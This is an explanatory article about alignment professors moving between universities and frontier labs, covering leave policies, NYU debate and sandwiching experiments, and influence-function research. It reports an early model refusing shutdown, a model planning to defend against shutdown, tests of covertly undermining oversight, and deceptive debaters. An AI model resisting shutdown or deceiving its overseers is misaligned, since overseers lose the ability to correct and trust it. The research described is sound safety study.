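# Alignment researchers who move between universities and frontier AI labs

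## Leaves, joint posts and permanent moves between universities and AI companies

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what people intend, including systems more capable than the people overseeing them. Since 2022, a number of professors who work on it have gone to frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, chiefly Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI (GPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Some took leave, some held both jobs at once and some resigned from their universities. Many of their students went too. These moves raise the question of whether academic alignment, meaning the alignment research that university employees lead and the students they train, can sustain itself or mostly trains future lab employees.

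Developers train language models partly by rewarding answers that people rate highly. A model can then learn to give answers that look right to the rater even when they are wrong. These errors are harder to catch when the model does work that the rater can't check. Alignment researchers look for training methods that avoid problems like this and for ways to detect them.

A safety team is a group inside a frontier lab that studies or reduces the risks of the lab's models. Much of its work resembles academic alignment research, but it also has to meet a release schedule. The team tests the next model for dangerous abilities and deceptive behaviour, and builds the filters and monitors that are released with it. It can also work on unreleased models, with far more computing power than a university group can usually afford.

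Professors have tenure, which lab employees lack. Stanford's *Appointments, Reappointments and Promotions* defines tenure as security of appointment until retirement. A university can still dismiss a tenured professor for serious misconduct, but not because a paper annoyed a donor or a topic went out of fashion. This protection covers only the university post. A professor who moves to a lab works there on the lab's terms, and whether they keep their tenure at the university depends on the arrangement.

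### The four arrangements

The table gives the usual pattern. Individual contracts vary and few of them are public, so the column on ownership is the least certain.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who supervises students | Who owns the results | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabbatical | The university, at full or reduced salary | Usually the professor | The university's normal rules apply | The professor goes back to teaching |
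| Leave of absence | The company | The professor, a colleague or both, depending on the university | Normally the company, for work done there | Return, renewal or resignation |
| Joint appointment | Both employers | The professor | Depends on the contracts and on which employer a project belongs to | No fixed date |
| Permanent move | The company | A colleague, unless the professor keeps some university title | Normally the company | No right of return |

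A **sabbatical** is a periodic research leave funded by the university. Under the University of Toronto's *Article 4* (2023), a professor can apply after every six years of service for six months at full salary or twelve months at 87.5 percent (90 percent for the first leave after tenure). The University of California is less generous. According to UCLA's *Synopsis of Academic Personnel Manual Section 740*, a professor earns a year off at 67 percent of salary after six years of service, or at full salary after nine.

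Because the university pays for a sabbatical, it restricts other work. NYU Steinhardt's *Sabbatical Leave Policies and Procedures* prohibits regular paid employment elsewhere, with some exceptions for sponsored research. UC also generally bars gainful employment, but UC Santa Cruz's *Campus Academic Personnel Manual* allows professors on sabbatical to do as much outside professional work as in an ordinary year, which is 39 days for most. That is enough time to consult for a lab but far too little for a full-time job. A professor said to be spending a "sabbatical" working full-time at an AI company may therefore be on what the university would call unpaid leave.

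UC also requires professors who take a sabbatical to return for at least as long as the sabbatical lasted, or refund the salary they received during it. The chancellor, who heads the campus, may allow unpaid leave before they return, for no longer than the sabbatical itself. A UC professor could therefore spend one paid year on research and a second year at a company without university pay, and still owe the university a third year of service.

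A professor on **leave of absence** keeps the university post but stops doing its normal work and, in the cases relevant here, draws a salary from the company. This is the arrangement that fits a full-time lab job, and universities differ considerably in how long they let it last.

Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences (FAS) grants leave for one year at a time and never for more than two years in a row, after which the professor must return or resign (Harvard FAS, *Chapter 3A*). The second unpaid year is mainly for public service. Harvard's school of public health is a little less strict about the second year. It allows one year of leave and one renewal, then terminates the appointment of anyone who has not come back (Harvard Chan School, 2023). Stanford Medicine's *Leaves* limits faculty on twelve-month appointments to 24 months of leave at a stretch, and normally to 24 months in any seven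 years.

The University of California (UC) sets no fixed limit on the total length of an unpaid leave. Its *Leaves of Absence/Other Leaves Without Pay* (2025) allows a leave of up to a year, which the campus can renew for up to a year at a time, "but not indefinitely". Leaves beyond one year normally go only to faculty with tenure or an equivalent security of employment. The reasons UC accepts include "innovation and entrepreneurship activities", and work for an outside organisation should improve what the professor can contribute after coming back. In practice, the campus decides again each year, weighing the department's teaching and research needs. At least in the 2013 text of UC's *Leaves of Absence/General*, the university presumes that a professor has resigned after 30 days' absence beyond the end of an approved leave.

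Money is less of an obstacle than time. Harvard FAS's *Chapter 3C* ordinarily bars a professor on a full-salary sabbatical from taking a second salary. A professor on unpaid leave or a half-salary sabbatical may take outside pay, and the total may exceed normal university earnings if the outside organisation pays the professor directly.

University leave rules conflict most over students. According to Columbia's School of International and Public Affairs, its faculty on leave remain responsible for guiding their thesis students and should attend thesis defences remotely if they cannot come in person. The University of Chicago's *Academic Leaves* likewise requires professors on research leave to keep advising graduate students as usual, though a research leave is not a company job. For company jobs, Harvard's *Guidelines for Managing Faculty Research Portfolio During Leave of Absence* (2024)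 call for a "firewall" between the company work and university duties such as research and mentoring. Professors on unpaid leave for a year or more in a full-time outside position cannot conduct any research at Harvard during that time. Professors at UC Merced need their dean's permission before they involve a student in any outside professional activity, even during unpaid leave.

Much of this caution comes from questions of ownership. A UC professor on unpaid leave is still a university employee, bound by the university's policies on intellectual property, conflict of interest and the use of university resources. The company's contract will normally give it a claim to what the professor makes on company time. Both employers may then have a claim to the same idea, and the obvious way to avoid this is to keep the projects separate. That keeps students' thesis work from becoming company property,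 but it also means they cannot take part in the work their adviser now spends most of the week on.

In a **joint appointment**, the professor works for the university and the company at the same time. Universities have long allowed some outside work, and their limits are similar. UC allows 39 days, or 312 hours, which is about one day a week over a nine-month academic year. Harvard FAS's *Chapter 3D* caps outside work at 20 percent of total professional effort, or one day in five, including during paid leave.

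A professor who spends half the week at a lab is far over either limit, so a joint post on that scale needs an arrangement such as a part-time university contract or a partial leave. At UC, outside employment of any size also needs prior approval, because the university puts it in the category most likely to create a conflict of commitment. UCLA's *2025-26 Annual Conflict of Commitment Memo* says this conflict occurs when outside activities interfere with what a professor owes to students, colleagues or the university. A conflict of interest, by contrast, occurs when money or another private stake sways someone's judgment. The 39-day cap doesn't apply during unpaid leave, but under UC Santa Barbara's *Conflict of Commitment and Outside Professional Activities*, professors must still seek approval for outside activities and report them.

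In a permanent move, the professor resigns and gives up tenure. Their doctoral students then need a new supervisor or follow them to the company. Some professors keep an adjunct or emeritus title, which lets them continue advising a student or two. This can look like a joint appointment on a department's web page, so a title alone is weak evidence that someone still works at a university.

### How joint posts spread, and whether they are going away

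The Becker Friedman Institute, an economics centre at the University of Chicago, dates the start of AI research's shift from universities to large technology firms to 2013. That year Geoffrey Hinton, a University of Toronto professor and a pioneer of neural networks, sold a startup from his Toronto lab to Google and joined the company with two graduate students. He then divided his time between Google and the university. Later that year Facebook hired Yann LeCun of New York University to run its new AI laboratory, and he kept his professorship.

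In the years before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Facebook's laboratory all allowed established academics to keep their university posts, at least part-time. While this lasted, the company got a famous researcher, the university kept a teacher, and students had an adviser who knew what industry was doing.

Professors disagree about whether joint posts between universities and AI companies have become less common. For the *Fortune* article *AI companies are throwing big money at newly minted PhDs*, Sternlicht (2025) interviewed engineering professors and department chairs at Johns Hopkins, Chicago, Northwestern and New York University. Some had seen no change in how often companies and universities agree on such posts. Anasse Bari, a computer scientist at New York University, thought the model had declined because companies now offer millions of dollars for full-time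 commitment and universities cannot keep up. Neither side gave figures, and Sternlicht interviewed only people who had stayed in faculty jobs, not those who had chosen to leave.

Bari's explanation is plausible, but single cases can be hard to interpret. Shimon Whiteson works on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) rather than on alignment. The University of Oxford page of Whiteson's research group lists two jobs, professor of computer science at Oxford and senior staff research scientist at Waymo UK, part of the self-driving car company. Like Hinton's case, Whiteson's involved a startup, the spin-out Latent Logic, which Waymo bought in 2019. In 2026 Whiteson moved to Google DeepMind as director of research to build a new team on multi-agent learning, according to an event notice, Rora Webinars' *Fireside Chat with Shimon Whiteson*. The Oxford page confirms the joint post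 with Waymo but not one with DeepMind, so it is unclear whether a frontier lab agreed to a similar arrangement.

### What each view of academic alignment predicts

If academic alignment is a separate tradition, four patterns should appear in researchers' careers and papers, and the opposite patterns should appear if it is a training ground for AI companies.

1. **Research questions.** A tradition has questions of its own, which its members would go on asking if the labs lost interest. In a training ground the topics follow the labs' agendas. Overlap alone proves little here, since labs also borrow from universities, and what matters is who took up a question first and who keeps at it.

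2. **Graduates who become professors.** A tradition reproduces itself, while a training ground sends its graduates to safety teams. The bar for a tradition is lower than it looks. A professor who trains fifteen doctoral students over a career needs only one of them to become a professor for the number of posts to hold steady. Most graduates could go to industry, as some 70 percent of new AI PhDs in the United States did in 2023 by the figure Sternlicht quotes, and the field could still sustain itself. It would be in trouble if almost nobody stayed, or if the professors themselves left faster than new ones arrived.

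3. **Returns.** People who belong to a tradition should come back to it from the labs, at least sometimes. This is where the leave rules become useful as evidence. A professor in the first year of leave has not had to choose yet. One who reaches Harvard's two-year limit has to give up either the lab or tenure, and that choice tells us much more. At UC, where the limit is vaguer, the moment of choice may come later.

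4. **Published criticism.** Members of a tradition should be free to publish criticism of the labs, and some should do it, including people who have worked there. In a training ground both students and professors have reasons to hold back, since the students want jobs and the professors want access to models. Silence is ambiguous, however. It may mean restraint, or it may mean that the person agrees with the lab. Arguments over whether joint posts make this worse turn on the same difficulty.

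Both descriptions can be partly true. Law schools train practising lawyers and also support legal scholars who write for one another, and few people think they must choose between the two. Academic alignment could likewise have a small core of professors pursuing their own questions and a much larger number of students who go on to Anthropic or OpenAI. The answers could also differ by criterion. A group might choose its own problems and criticise the labs freely, and still have all its graduates go to work there.

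## Samuel Bowman's long leave from New York University

Samuel Bowman founded an alignment research group at New York University (NYU) in 2022 and started working at Anthropic the same year. As of September 2026, he still worked at Anthropic and was still officially an associate professor at NYU. NYU and Anthropic ran experiments on the same problem within a year of each other, which allows a direct comparison of a university's alignment research with a lab's.

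### How a one-year visit became a "long-term leave"

Bowman came to NYU in 2016, straight from a doctorate at Stanford on neural networks for language. In April 2022 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds alignment research, listed him among the recipients of a $14.5 million round of grants. The next month he advertised jobs in a forum post titled *NYU is hiring alignment-interested researchers!* He wanted to set up a centre at NYU inspired by Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. He warned applicants that he would mentor them less closely "next year than in future years", because he would be visiting Anthropic. At this point he seems to have expected to be away for about a year.

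Bowman's leave began that summer. He got tenure at about the same time, so he had a permanent job to go back to. On an old NYU page, he listed the tenure in his news just before the founding of the group.

During the first year, people called the arrangement a sabbatical. AISafety.info's *What is Sam Bowman researching?*, a page for newcomers to the field, dated it to the 2022–2023 academic year. In *Podcast episode*, an interview from February 2023, Potts (2023) introduced Bowman, his former doctoral student, as on sabbatical. Bowman spoke of "visiting" Anthropic and of what he would do more of after the sabbatical. Whether NYU paid any of his salary that year isn't public, so "sabbatical" may have been a loose name for unpaid leave.

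The return date then moved back and eventually disappeared. On the same old NYU page, undated but evidently later than the interview, Bowman described an "extended research leave" lasting "through at least 2025". He was spending most of his time leading a research group at Anthropic. He still advised research at NYU but took no new students, and on his NYU *Advising and Admissions* page he ruled out new students, visitors and staff for both 2023–24 and 2024–25. In another archived version of his website, he was "on leave" with no end date, but still one of the Alignment Research Group's leaders. By November 2025 he had changed this to "long-term leave" and wrote that he had helped lead the group "during 2022-24". His biography on the Foresight Institute's *Samuel Bowman* page, as of September 2026, includes the phrase "When I was active at NYU".

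Under Harvard's two-year limit, Bowman would have had to choose between the lab and tenure in 2024. NYU has evidently not made him choose, so after four years he has neither returned nor resigned. His leave is therefore weaker evidence than a resignation would be. Still, he writes about the university job in the past tense, which he probably would not do if he expected to return soon.

### Why Bowman started a group at NYU

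Bowman gave his reasons in a founding post on NYU's website, written for fellow researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. He argued that progress in the field was fast and that much of it was accidental. GPT-3 turned out to be a good basis for step-by-step reasoning, though nobody had designed it for that. Another decade or so at the same rate could plausibly produce systems that match people at most language use, reasoning and planning. People would then give such systems long-range goals, and a system that pursues almost any goal hard enough has a reason to gather resources and avoid being turned off.

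He thought ordinary testing might miss the problem. Suppose developers train a model to be truthful and the training appears to succeed. A model with little grasp of its situation may have learned to tell the truth, but one that understands who its developers are may have learned to say whatever they believe. Both models would give the same answers wherever the developers are right, and the developers could not easily notice where their own beliefs are wrong.

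Bowman saw two options. The first was to stop all research that could lead to powerful AI, which he thought would require unprecedented global surveillance and give up most of the benefits. He preferred the second, making sure that people build and use these systems responsibly. As his part of that work, he chose alignment because many of its open problems looked like NLP problems.

About a dozen researchers signed on at the start. They planned to test ways of using an unreliable AI system to help people supervise it, and to study whether a model trained to be truthful on easy questions stays truthful on hard ones. They also wanted to know how far a model's written reasoning can diverge from what it does. In the interview with Potts, Bowman said he wanted questions that would outlast the weaknesses of current models. He also saw a need for research on these systems' limits that commercial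 incentives might not reward, which is close to what a separate academic tradition would aim for.

The group was also close to the labs from the beginning. In the founding post, Bowman pointed readers looking for a job to Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind, the nonprofit Redwood Research and one university group, Jacob Steinhardt's lab at Berkeley. He admitted that some of these places might be doing some of the most dangerous work, but thought that if they were hiring people for safety, it was worth making sure those people succeeded. On the advising page he explained that he could refer people to Anthropic only if he had worked with them directly for several months. Members of his own group could meet that condition more easily than most outsiders. How many of them he referred isn't public.

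### Two experiments on scalable oversight

Much of the group's early work was on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising an AI system on tasks that the supervisor can't check alone. This is awkward to study because an experiment needs both a model that knows more than its supervisor and someone who knows the right answers and can tell whether the supervision worked. In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task on which the model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Ordinary people try to get reliable answers out of the model without expert help, and experts then mark the results.

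Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simplified version at Anthropic in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. They used a very basic method, in which people chatted with a 52-billion-parameter Anthropic model and then answered a multiple-choice question themselves. One group of five took exam questions on specialised subjects from the MMLU test. Another five took QuALITY, a set of questions about short stories of around 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit that was too short for reading the story. Each person answered 100 questions with the model's help, then a different set without it.

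| Share of correct answers | MMLU | QuALITY (five minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| People with the model, weighted vote of four | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People and the model together did better than either alone, as the researchers had hoped. But the figures cover only four people per task. The researchers dropped the strongest participant from each group because these two scored 84 and 89 percent without help, better than the model. That makes sense for a sandwiching experiment, but it makes it harder to see cases where the model doesn't help. Participants also learned the right answer after every question, which someone supervising a system more capable than themselves would not. They sometimes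 trusted the model too much. When the four participants' combined vote reached the scale's maximum confidence, 99 percent, it was right 81 percent of the time on MMLU and 88 percent on QuALITY.

The NYU group tested a more ambitious method, debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei had proposed in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers, and a human judge decides between them. Debate's proponents hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so that a system trained to win debates learns to tell the truth.

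Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) mainly used people as the debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, because few models in 2023 could argue well enough for a fair test. They hired 12 undergraduates from the NYU debate team, who took part alongside six of the researchers and a master's student. Two debaters read a science fiction story from QuALITY and defended opposite answers to a question about it. The judge saw only their arguments and the short quotations they chose to reveal from the story. After each round the judge gave a probability for each answer and either stopped or asked for another round.

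The judge's score was log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the final probability on the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge asked to continue. A judge who ends with 80 percent on the right answer after two extra rounds scores about −0.42, while one who puts 50 percent on it without asking to continue scores −1. Judges therefore did best by reporting their true beliefs and stopping once another round was unlikely to help.

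For comparison, the researchers used "consultancy", in which the judge talks to a single expert who argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. They meant this as a worst-case version of training on human ratings, where no opponent points out the model's errors.

Judges were right in 84 percent of debates and 74 percent of consultancies. The highest possible accuracy was about 92.5 percent, since some questions were ambiguous or had faulty answers. Debates also took fewer rounds, averaging 2.7 compared with 4 for consultancies. Dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40 percent of the time, usually by withholding the evidence that would have settled the question. Judges averaged a score of −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies, where they would have scored higher by answering fifty-fifty at the start.

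The difference in accuracy is promising but only just significant (*p* = 0.04, or 0.049 after allowing for differences between judges). The researchers also added consultancy in June 2023, four months after they began collecting debates, so the mix of participants differed between debate and consultancy. An earlier team that included Bowman had found no significant benefit from debates of one or two turns, but the judges in those experiments had only 90 seconds to skim the text and could not question the debaters.

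The advantage also disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the experts. Judges were right 78 percent of the time with AI debate and 80 percent with AI consultancy. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, who were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87 percent) than for the right one (74 percent). The NYU researchers concluded that debate may become useful as models get better at deception, and proposed training AI debaters against an AI judge that imitates human judges.

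A later review, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), gives reasons to be careful with that step. If the AI judge is imperfectly aligned, it may pass on hidden biases, or a stronger model may learn to exploit it. The review also treats a more basic problem as unsolved. People can't easily verify that an oversight method works on the very tasks they need it for, and it is unclear what an overseer should do when a system trained this way seems to be misbehaving.

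### Whether NYU and Anthropic pursued different questions

The two papers address the same question, and Bowman worked on both. Both experiments used QuALITY, and Michael and colleagues describe their design as a variant of the sandwiching experiment that Bowman's team ran at Anthropic. But the accuracy figures can't be compared directly, because the Anthropic participants chose among four answers and the NYU judges between two. Guessing would have scored 25 percent in the Anthropic experiment and 50 percent in the NYU one.

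NYU's debate research was more than an extension of Anthropic's agenda. Bowman already had money for a debate project at NYU in May 2022, before his leave began. QuALITY, which the Anthropic team used, also came from NYU. The NYU group was already running pilots for a trial of debate when Bowman and colleagues ended their paper by saying they were eager to see such trials. According to Michael and colleagues, the money for the NYU trial came from Eric and Wendy Schmidt, Open Philanthropy and the US National Science Foundation, not Anthropic, and OpenAI gave free use of GPT-4. Bowman helped design the experiment and raised funds, and people based mainly at NYU collected and analysed the data.

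OpenAI researchers had run debates between people on physics questions in 2020, before NYU's work on debate. NYU added a careful test with human debaters, which needed a year of patient organising and very little computing power. That suited the NYU Alignment Research Group, whose 2023 advertisement, *Postdoc/Research Scientist Position in Language Model Alignment*, offered a share of "30+ high-end GPUs on a good day", some cloud computing, and a salary of at least $90,000 for a renewable one-year post. The work at NYU and OpenAI looks more like a division of labour within one field than two traditions with separate questions.

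### The group without Bowman

The group still exists, but NYU and Bowman give different accounts of who leads it. On July 30, 2026, NYU (2026) announced that Microsoft had chosen the group for its External Red Team Alliance, a network of universities that study AI safety and security, and had given it $25,000 in unrestricted funding. In the announcement, NYU names Bowman and the computer scientists He He and Mengye Ren as the group's leaders, whereas Bowman dates his own leadership to 2022–24.

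Bowman's dates are probably the better guide to who runs the group day to day. The announcement also calls He He an assistant professor, although her mentor profile at MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, already listed her as an associate professor in April 2026. NYU is slow to update its pages. In September 2026, the NYU Center for Data Science's *Sam Bowman* profile still said his leave would last "through at least Spring 2025". Bowman may also have kept a nominal role, since he never resigned from the university. The gift is small, less than a third of what the group offered to pay one postdoc for a year.

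The NYU Alignment Research Group keeps no joint list of papers and sends readers to its members' own pages, so it is harder to tell what the group as a whole published in 2025 and 2026. He He's MATS profile lists scalable oversight, the original question, among her research interests, so interest in it has at least continued since Bowman's departure.

Former members of the group have gone to both universities and companies. Shi Feng, a postdoc whom Bowman and He He supervised together, became an assistant professor at George Washington University. He He's page of former advisees, *PhD students*, last updated around 2024, lists two more postdocs who became professors, at Purdue and NYU Shanghai. All three doctoral graduates on the page went to companies: Yanda Chen to Anthropic, Trieu Trinh to Google DeepMind and Yuanzhe Pang, the lead author of QuALITY, to Meta. The page covers only He He's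 advisees, not all of whom worked on alignment, but it does suggest that alignment researchers at NYU can still get faculty jobs. Julian Michael, who led the debate experiment as an NYU research scientist, later ran a safety laboratory at the data company Scale AI and then moved to Meta to work on alignment, according to his own page.

At least one other person, Pavel Izmailov, has a post at both NYU and Anthropic. In July 2026, an NYU machine learning group's page of former members listed Izmailov as an assistant professor at NYU and a scientist at Anthropic. The page did not show how Izmailov divides the time between them.

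## Roger Grosse and David Duvenaud, two Toronto professors at Anthropic

Roger Grosse and David Duvenaud are associate professors of computer science at the University of Toronto who have written papers together since 2013. By the summer of 2023, both were working at Anthropic. Grosse started there as a visitor and now works at both the company and the university. Duvenaud left Anthropic after about sixteen months, returned to Toronto and took up a subject far from his work at the company.

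In a December 2023 talk, *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, Grosse called himself a "visiting researcher" at Anthropic. On his university page, he now describes himself as both a Toronto professor and a member of technical staff on Anthropic's Alignment Science team. He does not say how he divides his time, so it is unclear how much of a professor's normal work he still does.

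Duvenaud worked at Anthropic from June 2023 to October 2024, according to his CV (last updated June 8, 2026). MATS's *David Duvenaud* describes this as a sabbatical, but a Toronto sabbatical lasts twelve months at most, so he probably needed another kind of leave for the rest. At Anthropic, he led a team of five that built tests of whether a model could secretly undermine human oversight.

An undated University of Toronto directory page lists Duvenaud as "On Leave", but its biography still calls him an assistant professor, so the page seems outdated and is poor evidence that he never came back. According to his CV, he has co-chaired the university's Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society since 2024 and gave a distinguished lecture in Toronto's computer science series in October 2025.

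### How influence functions work

When a researcher asked an early prototype of Claude to consent to a shutdown, the model refused and replied that it enjoyed living and learning. It might have been copying a passage from its training data, imitating fictional robots or reasoning its way to self-preservation. These explanations have very different implications for safety, and researchers can't tell from the answer alone which is right. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues tried to find out which training documents had contributed most to answers like this one.

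Influence functions estimate how a model's answer would change if a suspect document were removed from its training data. Testing this directly means training the model again without the document, which costs millions of dollars per attempt, so nobody can do it for many documents. Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s to find data points with an outsized effect on an analysis. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought them to deep learning in 2017.

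Suppose that training finds the parameters θ* with the lowest average loss over *N* examples, where the loss *L* measures how badly the model predicts an example. Now add an example *z* with a small weight ε. At the new optimum, the slope of the total loss is again zero. Differentiating that condition with respect to ε gives the rate at which the parameters move:

dθ*/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, θ*)

The gradient ∇*L* is the direction in which the loss on the new example rises fastest, so the minus sign moves the parameters towards a better fit to that example. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, and it measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. In directions where it curves sharply, a small move would worsen the fit to the existing data, so the new example shifts the parameters only slightly.

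Researchers usually care about some behaviour *f*, such as the log-probability of a particular answer, more than about the parameters themselves. By the chain rule,

influence of *z* on *f* = −∇*f*(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, θ*)

One added copy of *z* has weight 1/*N*, so the estimated change in *f* is the influence divided by *N*. Removing an example corresponds to a weight of −1/*N*.

A model with one parameter shows how accurate the estimate is. The model predicts the same number θ for everything, with loss ½(θ − *z*)², so its best prediction is the average of the data. If ten numbers average 4 and an eleventh, 15, is added, the gradient is 4 − 15 = −11 and the Hessian is 1, so the influence on θ is 11 and the estimated change is 11/10 = 1.1. The estimated new average is therefore 5.1, while the true one is 55/11 = 5. Removing a 13 from the original ten gives an estimate of 3.1 and a true average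 of 3. The errors come from treating a curved relationship as a straight line, and they shrink as the dataset grows. If the original average of 4 came from 1,000 numbers, the estimated change from adding a 15 would be 0.011, and the true change about 0.01099.

### Why large models need an approximation

The Hessian has one row and one column for every parameter. The largest model in the 2023 study had 52 billion parameters, so its Hessian would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, far too many to store, let alone invert.

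The formula also assumes that there is one best set of parameters and that training has reached it. Neither is true of a language model, because many settings fit the data about equally well and developers stop training early to save money and avoid overfitting. Several teams had found that influence functions were poor at predicting the effects of retraining. In 2022, Juhan Bae, a doctoral student of Grosse's, and colleagues found that most of the error came from these two assumptions.

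Bae's team proposed a different question that influence functions could answer well, which is how the finished model's parameters would change if it had to fit the new example slightly better while keeping its outputs and weights close to their current values. This question has a clear answer even if training stopped early. In the formula, G + λI replaces H, where G is a simplified Hessian and λ is a small positive number added along the diagonal so that the matrix always has an inverse.

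G is still as large as H, so Grosse and colleagues shrank it using K-FAC, a method Grosse and James Martens published in 2015 for speeding up training. K-FAC summarises each layer separately with two small matrices, one for the signals entering the layer and one for the gradients at its output. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its exact block of G would have a trillion entries. K-FAC uses only two matrices of about a million entries each, and inverting them is enough to invert the block. The team used a refined version called EK-FAC, which also stores a corrected scale for each of the million directions.

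Grosse said they had first thought of this as a naive baseline, too fast to be accurate. But on small datasets and on a language model with 810 million parameters, it matched Bae's version of the right answer about as well as the standard method, which can take thousands of steps for each query, and it took far less time. The test did not settle whether Bae's question is close enough to the one people want answered, which is what would happen if they retrained the model without the document.

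The second bottleneck was that each candidate document needs its own gradient, and computing gradients for the whole training set takes as much computation as training the model. The researchers first narrowed the search to the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query, but this excluded the documents they found most interesting, which resembled the query in meaning but not in wording. They then searched an unfiltered sample of at least 10 million sequences. To save computation, they calculated each training gradient once and compared it with about 50 queries at a time.

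### What the 2023 study found

The team studied four Anthropic models with between 810 million and 52 billion parameters. They found that most answers drew on a great many training sequences, with little sign that the models were reciting a handful of documents. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1 percent of sequences accounted for between 12 and 52 percent of the total positive influence, depending on the query. But in the eight queries whose distributions the team plotted, no single sequence had an influence above 1, the level at which one more copy would make the answer about 2.7 times as likely.

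In larger models, the most influential training sequences were related to the answer more abstractly. For the shutdown refusal, the top sequences in the smallest model merely shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the answer. One was about Anglican bishops in colonial America. In the largest model, the top sequence was a scene from Arthur C. Clarke's *2010: Odyssey Two* in which the computer HAL seems lonely, and the next was about a man close to death in a desert. When the researchers translated the exchange into Korean and Turkish, the English documents had almost no influence on the smallest model's answer but influenced the largest model's answer as much as they had in English.

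In another test, the prompt told a model to think like a superintelligent agent and plan the production of paperclips. The model proposed defending its factory against attempts to shut it down. The training sequences that most influenced this response were almost all articles about the dangers of powerful AI, and many discussed this thought experiment. Grosse said that the same question about staplers did not produce such a plan. He and his colleagues concluded that the model was imitating text from its training data. They called this only weak evidence against real planning, since a planning ability learned from thousands of examples would not be visible in any single one.

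The most surprising result was that word order affected how much a model would learn from a sentence. The researchers invented a fact, that the first president of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and measured how much various sentences would help a model complete it. Rewording made little difference as long as the name came last. "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia", which puts the name first, had much less influence, no more than the name alone. The model would apparently learn the name from that sentence but not its connection to Astrobia.

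Nobody had yet tested this prediction by training a model. Owain Evans and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 on made-up facts in one order and tested it on them in the reverse order. Grosse reported in his talk that the model did no better than chance. The effect is now called the reversal curse. This result is the best evidence that the method can discover something real about language models, though it is only one confirmed prediction.

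The study covered pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, but not fine-tuning, which turns the model into an assistant. Grosse thought fine-tuning was the most important stage of training. If a model ever starts scheming against its developers, he expects the cause to be an unintended effect of fine-tuning. The team also examined smaller models than the one that had given the strange answers, and took into account only the parameters in one type of layer.

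### What came from Toronto and what needed Anthropic

Most of the method came from universities. Grosse told his audience that the project relied heavily on Bae's doctoral research, and K-FAC was already eight years old. The first accuracy tests used standard academic datasets, such as collections of small images, which a university group could easily handle.

The findings about language models depended on Anthropic's resources. Researchers had previously applied influence functions only to models with up to 300 million parameters, and the patterns that made the study interesting appeared only in much larger ones. Anthropic supplied these larger models, their training data and the computing power to search it. One of its engineers, Nelson Elhage, built the core software. University researchers can now download models of this size, but they would also need the training data, which few developers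 publish.

So Grosse brought a question and a set of tools to Anthropic and kept working on both there. Judging by who asked the question first, this part of academic alignment was not following Anthropic's agenda, but it did come to depend on Anthropic's resources, at least for a while.

Grosse has since tried to extend the work to fine-tuning. In 2024 he received a senior fellowship for this project, which Schmidt Sciences describes in *Roger Grosse*. He wants to determine which properties of a model have changed after a stage of training. He also wants to find rare behaviours, such as carrying out a malign plan, or put an upper limit on their probability. Developers would need to do both to argue convincingly that a powerful model is safe. The fellowship gives him outside money for alignment research while he works at Anthropic.

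At Toronto, Grosse supervises projects that use influence functions to study two puzzling effects of training. In out-of-context reasoning, a model pieces together a fact that no single training document contains. In one experiment, a team that included Grosse and Evans fine-tuned a model only on the distances between an unnamed city and other cities, and the model could then identify the city as Paris. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. An ordinary text search is unlikely to explain either effect, because the documents responsible need not resemble the behaviour.

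Influence functions may not explain them either. Grosse and colleagues warned that their approximation cannot represent learning that requires several layers to change together. They also expected fine-tuning to be harder to analyse than pretraining, because its results depend on everything the model learned earlier.

### Duvenaud's change of subject

Duvenaud was interested in alignment well before he joined Anthropic. He helped organise a workshop on aligned AI at the NeurIPS conference in 2017, although he was better known for developing new kinds of neural network. In January 2025, three months after leaving the company, he published *Gradual Disempowerment* with Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan and David Krueger. The paper assumes that alignment in the usual sense has succeeded and AI systems do what their operators want, and argues that humanity could still lose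 control of its future.

Duvenaud explained the reasoning in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast about global problems. He thinks Western states have treated their citizens well for the past two or three centuries largely because free and educated people made those states richer and stronger. Once machines do nearly all the work, a government gains little from looking after its people, and a company that keeps humans in important jobs loses to one that doesn't. People could lose control in this way even if almost everyone would prefer to keep people in charge.

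The paper follows the process through the economy, the state and culture. People might remain employable in principle, since there is always something useful left to do, but hiring them might not be worth the trouble. They would then live on investments or government payments. Citizens who depend on those payments have every reason to fight over them, which makes politics more dangerous, and they can no longer pressure the government by withholding their work. Human soldiers may refuse to take part in a coup, and robot soldiers would remove that obstacle. AI systems would also produce more and more culture, partly for one another, and it might stop serving human needs.

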